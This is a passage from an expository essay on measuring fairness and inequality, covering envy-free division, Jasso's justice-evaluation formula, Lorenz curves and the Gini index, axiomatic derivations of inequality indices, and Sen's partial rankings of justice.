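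| Piano | Car and 2,000 euros | Lena | 3,000 euros |
| Car | Piano and 2,000 euros | Both | 1,000 euros each |

The second division has fewer envious people than the third, but the third has less envy in total, 2,000 euros against 3,000. Counting envious people still requires only rankings, but it doesn't distinguish slight envy from strong. Adding up the euros requires assuming that a euro matters equally whoever gets it, which is doubtful if Lena is poor and Omar is rich. It also ranks the third division above the second, even though both people in the third would gladly swap shares. Measuring envy in utility instead of euros would require a common unit for Lena's scale and Omar's.

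The test doesn't always pick out a single division. Omar could get the car and up to 500 of the 2,000 euros without Lena envying him. *FairDivision Notes* also describes egalitarian-equivalence, another test that uses only each person's own preferences. A division passes if there is some bundle that everyone finds exactly as good as their own share. If Lena gets the piano and 1,500 euros and Omar gets the car and 500, the car with 500 euros is such a bundle.

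In *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, Varian (1974) called a division fair if it is both envy-free and efficient. A division is efficient if no other division would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Equal shares are always envy-free because they are identical, but they are often inefficient. If Lena and Omar each get half of some apples and half of some pears, and she prefers apples while he prefers pears, both can benefit from trading some of her pears for some of his apples.

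Such a trade won't create envy if people prefer a mixture of two shares to the worse of the two, as economists usually assume. After the trade, the average of Lena's and Omar's shares is still the equal half each started with. If Lena now preferred Omar's share to her own, she would also prefer that equal half to her own, so she wouldn't have traded. With more people, some may get better trades than others, and envy can arise. A market in which everyone has the same income and faces the same prices avoids this, because each person could have bought anyone else's share. An *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian reports that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's 1981 theory of equality of resources relies heavily on envy-free division.

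Production is a greater difficulty. *Equity with Dedicated Factors* reports that when people only exchange existing goods, envy-freeness is compatible with efficiency under very weak conditions, but that when they also produce goods, a suitable test has been hard to find. Suppose Omar produces twice as much per hour as Lena, and each keeps what they produce. Lena would rather have Omar's income for the same hours. Equal pay would end her envy, but it might weaken Omar's reason to work.

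*Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of formal tests, suggests that many economists avoid questions of fairness because the answers depend on value judgements. Testing for envy-freeness doesn't require comparing one person's well-being with another's, but treating envy-freeness as sufficient for fairness is still a value judgement.

### Jasso's justice evaluations

Research on what people consider just often uses a formula that the sociologist Guillermina Jasso published in 1978. Jasso's *(In)Equality and (In)Justice* describes its three elements: a person's actual reward, A, an observer's idea of the just reward for that person, C, and the observer's justice evaluation, J. The formula is

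J = θ ln(A/C).

If θ is 1, someone who gets exactly the just reward scores 0, someone who gets half of it scores −0.69, and someone who gets double scores +0.69. The actual reward A and the just reward C must be measured on a ratio scale in the same unit, which cancels in A/C. Jasso makes the constant θ positive for goods and negative for bads, so if θ is −1, a prison sentence twice as long as the just one scores −0.69. If just rewards are proportional to merit, Aristotle's condition holds whenever A/C is the same for everyone.

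One reason for using the logarithm is that it counts a shortfall more heavily than an equal excess. If the just pay is 1,000 euros, an underpayment of 500 euros gives −0.69, while an overpayment of 500 euros gives +0.41. The shortfall counts twice as much as the excess when the difference is about 618 euros. The formula also resembles laws in psychology that relate the strength of a sensation to the logarithm of its stimulus.

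There is also a mathematical reason to use the logarithm. Suppose the score depends only on the ratio A/C, and the effects of successive changes add up, so that going from a quarter of the just pay to half improves the score as much as going from half to all of it. If h(x) is the score for a ratio of x, then h(xy) = h(x) + h(y). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm.

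Only the requirement that changes add up rules out other plausible formulas. The formula A/C − C/A, for example, also depends only on the ratio, gives 0 for just pay and counts shortfalls more heavily than equal excesses. It gives +1.5 for double the just pay, −1.5 for half and −3.75 for a quarter. The second halving therefore counts for more than the first, whereas on Jasso's formula the two count equally. Unless observers can compare such steps, the choice between the formulas is a matter of definition, as Reid thought the dispute about force was.

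In surveys, respondents typically read short descriptions of fictional workers, with randomly varied characteristics and pay, and rate how underpaid or overpaid each one is. Researchers can ask respondents directly what a worker should earn, or they can infer it from the ratings. One way to infer it is to show a respondent the same worker at several levels of pay. Another is to show each worker at only one level and use all of the respondent's ratings together.

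Suppose Lena rates a nurse's pay −3 at 2,000 euros a month and +1 at 4,000. Doubling the pay raises her rating by 4, so her θ is 4/ln 2, or about 5.8. Her rating would be 0 at about 3,360 euros, a quarter of a doubling below 4,000. In tests, just rewards inferred from ratings were off by about 15% on average, which here would be about 500 euros.

Averaging scores over people is risky because θ differs between them. Suppose Lena earns half of what she considers just for herself, and Omar earns double what he considers just for himself. If both have a θ of 1, the average is 0. If Lena's θ is 3 and Omar's is still 1, her score is −2.08 and the average is −0.69. Lena may feel injustice more strongly than Omar, or she may use more extreme ratings, and the ratings don't show which.

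Researchers can divide each rating by the person's θ, which leaves the logarithm of A/C, and then average these logarithms. The average describes pay ratios precisely, but it measures how strongly people feel only if everyone feels the same about the same ratio. An average of 0 also hides that neither Lena nor Omar considers their own pay just. Averaging the logarithms without their signs avoids this and gives 0.69.

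When an observer thinks everyone should earn the same and the total is fixed, the average score measures inequality. Suppose three people share 12,000 euros a month, and the observer thinks each should get 4,000. With incomes of 2, 5 and 5 thousand, the average of ln(A/C) is −0.082. With incomes of 3, 3 and 6 thousand, it is −0.057, so the second distribution is closer to what the observer considers just. Other measures of inequality can rank the two distributions differently.

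### Two distributions that indices rank differently

Economists often compare distributions with Lorenz curves, which show what share of all income goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20% and so on. If everyone earns the same, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The Gini index is twice the area between this line and the actual curve, so it is 0 for perfect equality.

| Measure | (2, 5, 5) | (3, 3, 6) | More equal |
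|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the poorest third | 16.7% | 25% | (3, 3, 6) |
| Share of the poorest two thirds | 58.3% | 50% | (2, 5, 5) |
| Gini index | 1/6 | 1/6 | Tie |
| Geometric mean | 3.68 | 3.78 | (3, 3, 6) |
| Share of the richest person | 41.7% | 50% | (2, 5, 5) |

The Lorenz curves for the first two rows cross. To get from the first distribution to the second, we take 2 from one of the people with 5, and give 1 to the poorest person and 1 to the other person with 5. The first transfer narrows a gap and the second widens one. Some indices give more weight to the first transfer, and others to the second.

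For three people sharing a fixed total, ranking distributions by the Gini index is the same as ranking them by five times the lowest income plus three times the middle one plus the highest. If the poorest and richest each gain one unit and the middle person loses two, this sum changes by 5 − 6 + 1 = 0, so the Gini index stays the same. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three incomes, gives more weight to the poorest person's gain.

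If one Lorenz curve is above another at some point and never below it, every index that meets four standard conditions ranks the distribution with the higher curve as more equal. The conditions are that it doesn't matter who has which income, that only proportions matter, that copying the whole population changes nothing, and that inequality falls when a richer person gives to a poorer one without the two changing places. Lorenz curves therefore give a partial ranking, in which (4, 4, 4) is above both of our distributions, (1, 1, 10) is below both, and the two themselves are not ranked against each other.

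These measures require a ratio scale. Incomes of 1 and 3 have a Gini index of 0.25, and incomes of 10 and 20 have one of 0.17. If we add 10 to every number, the indices become 0.04 and 0.10, and the order reverses. This isn't a problem for incomes, because they have a natural zero. The zero of an interval scale is arbitrary, so we can't use these measures to compare inequality in well-being on such a scale.

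### What the axioms select

*Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2026) tries to derive the right index from axioms. One of its motivating examples has two people and three possible outcomes, which invite three tempting judgments that form a circle, so no numbers can represent them. The judgments are that (6, 6) is better than (5, 9) because it is equal, that (6, 7) is better than (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses, and that (5, 9) is better than (6, 7) because neither is equal and its total is higher. To rule out such circles, Wei requires the ranking to be transitive and complete, although transitivity alone is enough.

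Wei then rejects several common statistics, including the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose we multiply total well-being by 1 minus the variance. Six people at (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) then score 6.03, while six people at 1 score 6. If we multiply all the levels by 10, the ranking reverses, and the first group scores about −902 while the second scores 60. This is a sound objection to the formula, but not to the variance. The variance is in squared units, so subtracting it from 1 makes no sense. Dividing it by the square of the mean first would give a pure number and remove the problem.

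Wei's objection to a certain kind of rank weighting is better. Suppose the poorest person's well-being has a weight of 1, the next person's 0.9, the next 0.81 and so on. Then (1, 10) scores 10 and beats (2, 2), which scores 3.8. But if there are 20 people at each level instead of one, the equal distribution scores higher, even though the pattern of inequality is the same. The people with 10 now have weights too small to make up for the lower well-being of the others. The Gini index avoids this because its weights depend on a person's rank relative to the size of the population.

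The main theorem selects the Gini index by treating Lorenz curves much as expected utility theory treats gambles. It requires a complete, transitive and continuous ranking that places one curve at least as high as another whenever it is nowhere below it. It also requires independence under two kinds of mixing. Vertical mixing averages, for example, the income shares of the poorest third of people, while horizontal mixing averages the proportions of people who hold the bottom third of income. Mixing each of two curves with the same other curve, in either direction, must not change their order. Wei adds a condition that limits how sharply the ranking can react to tiny departures from equality, and gives counterexamples to two steps in an earlier proof by Rolf Aaberge that lacked this condition.

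Vertical and horizontal independence each lead to a weighted area under the curve. The weights may vary along the population axis under vertical independence, and along the income axis under horizontal independence. Wei proves that the two can produce the same ranking only if all the weights are equal. The measure is then the ordinary area under the curve, which gives the same ranking as the Gini index.

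Vertical independence is a substantive ethical assumption, as our two distributions show. Suppose each person's income is the average of their wages and their investment income, and investment income is distributed as (0, 0, 12), all of it going to a top earner. If wages are distributed as (3, 3, 6), incomes are (1.5, 1.5, 9). If wages are distributed as (2, 5, 5), incomes are (1, 2.5, 8.5). The geometric mean favoured (3, 3, 6) for wages alone, but with investment income included it favours (2, 5, 5), by 2.77 to 2.73. The Gini index still gives a tie. Someone who finds the geometric mean convincing can therefore keep it and reject vertical independence.

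A second theorem in the paper replaces independence with a condition about dividing a population into groups and combining comparisons of the groups. It leads to a family of indices related to those of the economist Anthony Atkinson. Most of them raise each person's share of income to some power and add the results. The choice of power can be decisive:

- With a power of ½, a larger sum means more equality. The sums of the square roots of the incomes are 5.89 and 5.91, so (3, 3, 6) is more equal.
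- With a power of 2, a smaller sum means more equality. Both sums are 54, so there is a tie.
- With a power of 3, a smaller sum again means more equality. The sums are 258 and 270, so (2, 5, 5) is more equal.

So even someone who accepts all the axioms of the second theorem still has to decide the ethical question on which the indices differ.

Neither theorem measures morality, despite the paper's title. The first proves that any ranking that meets certain conditions must be the Gini ranking, but it doesn't prove that justice meets those conditions. A ranking of societies also has to weigh equality against total well-being. Wei considers multiplying the total by 1 − λG, where G is the Gini index. The second theorem proves that one person's gain can never lower this score if and only if λ is at most n/(n − 1), where n is the number of people. For three people the limit is 1.5. If λ were 2,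 raising the richest person in (3, 3, 6) from 6 to 7 would lower the score from 8 to 7.67. The theorem sets a maximum for λ but doesn't determine how much weight equality should get within that limit.

### Sen's partial rankings

Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that a theory of justice doesn't need a complete ranking. In his best-known example, three children claim the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Sen thinks there is a serious argument for each claim, based on the use of the flute, on need or on the right to what one has made, so impartial people may still disagree about who should get it.

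They can still agree on many other comparisons. Suppose a fourth child can't play the flute, has as many toys as Anne and Carla, and did no work on it. Giving the flute to this child is no better on any of the three grounds than giving it to Anne, Bob or Carla, and worse on at least one. In the same way, people with different theories of justice can agree that a famine or slavery is unjust. Sen also argues, against theories such as Rawls's, that we don't need to describe a perfectly just society to compare two imperfect ones, just as we don't need to know about Mount Everest to compare the heights of two other mountains.

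This fits the evidence from inequality indices well. A few widely shared conditions are enough to rank distributions whose Lorenz curves don't cross, but ranking those whose curves do cross depends on assumptions that reasonable people can reject, such as independence or the choice of an exponent.

Institutions, however, often need more than a partial ranking. Someone has to get the flute, a court has to divide an estate, and a government has to choose one set of tax rates. A lottery or a vote can settle a single case, but an office that decides thousands of cases should treat similar ones alike. If it judged each case afresh, it might also make a series of changes that, like Lena's exchanges of careers, are each permissible but together leave everyone worse off.

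Such an office needs a rule that covers every case, and the rule can rank distributions that justice leaves unranked. Any finite partial ranking can be extended to a complete one, usually in many ways. A tax office could rank distributions of the same total by the Gini index and break ties by the geometric mean, and it would never contradict the ranking given by Lorenz curves that don't cross. Its preference for (3, 3, 6) over (2, 5, 5) would then be a convention, like driving on the right. The office could reasonably adopt a different tie-break next year, but not a rule that ranked (1, 1, 10) above (4, 4, 4).
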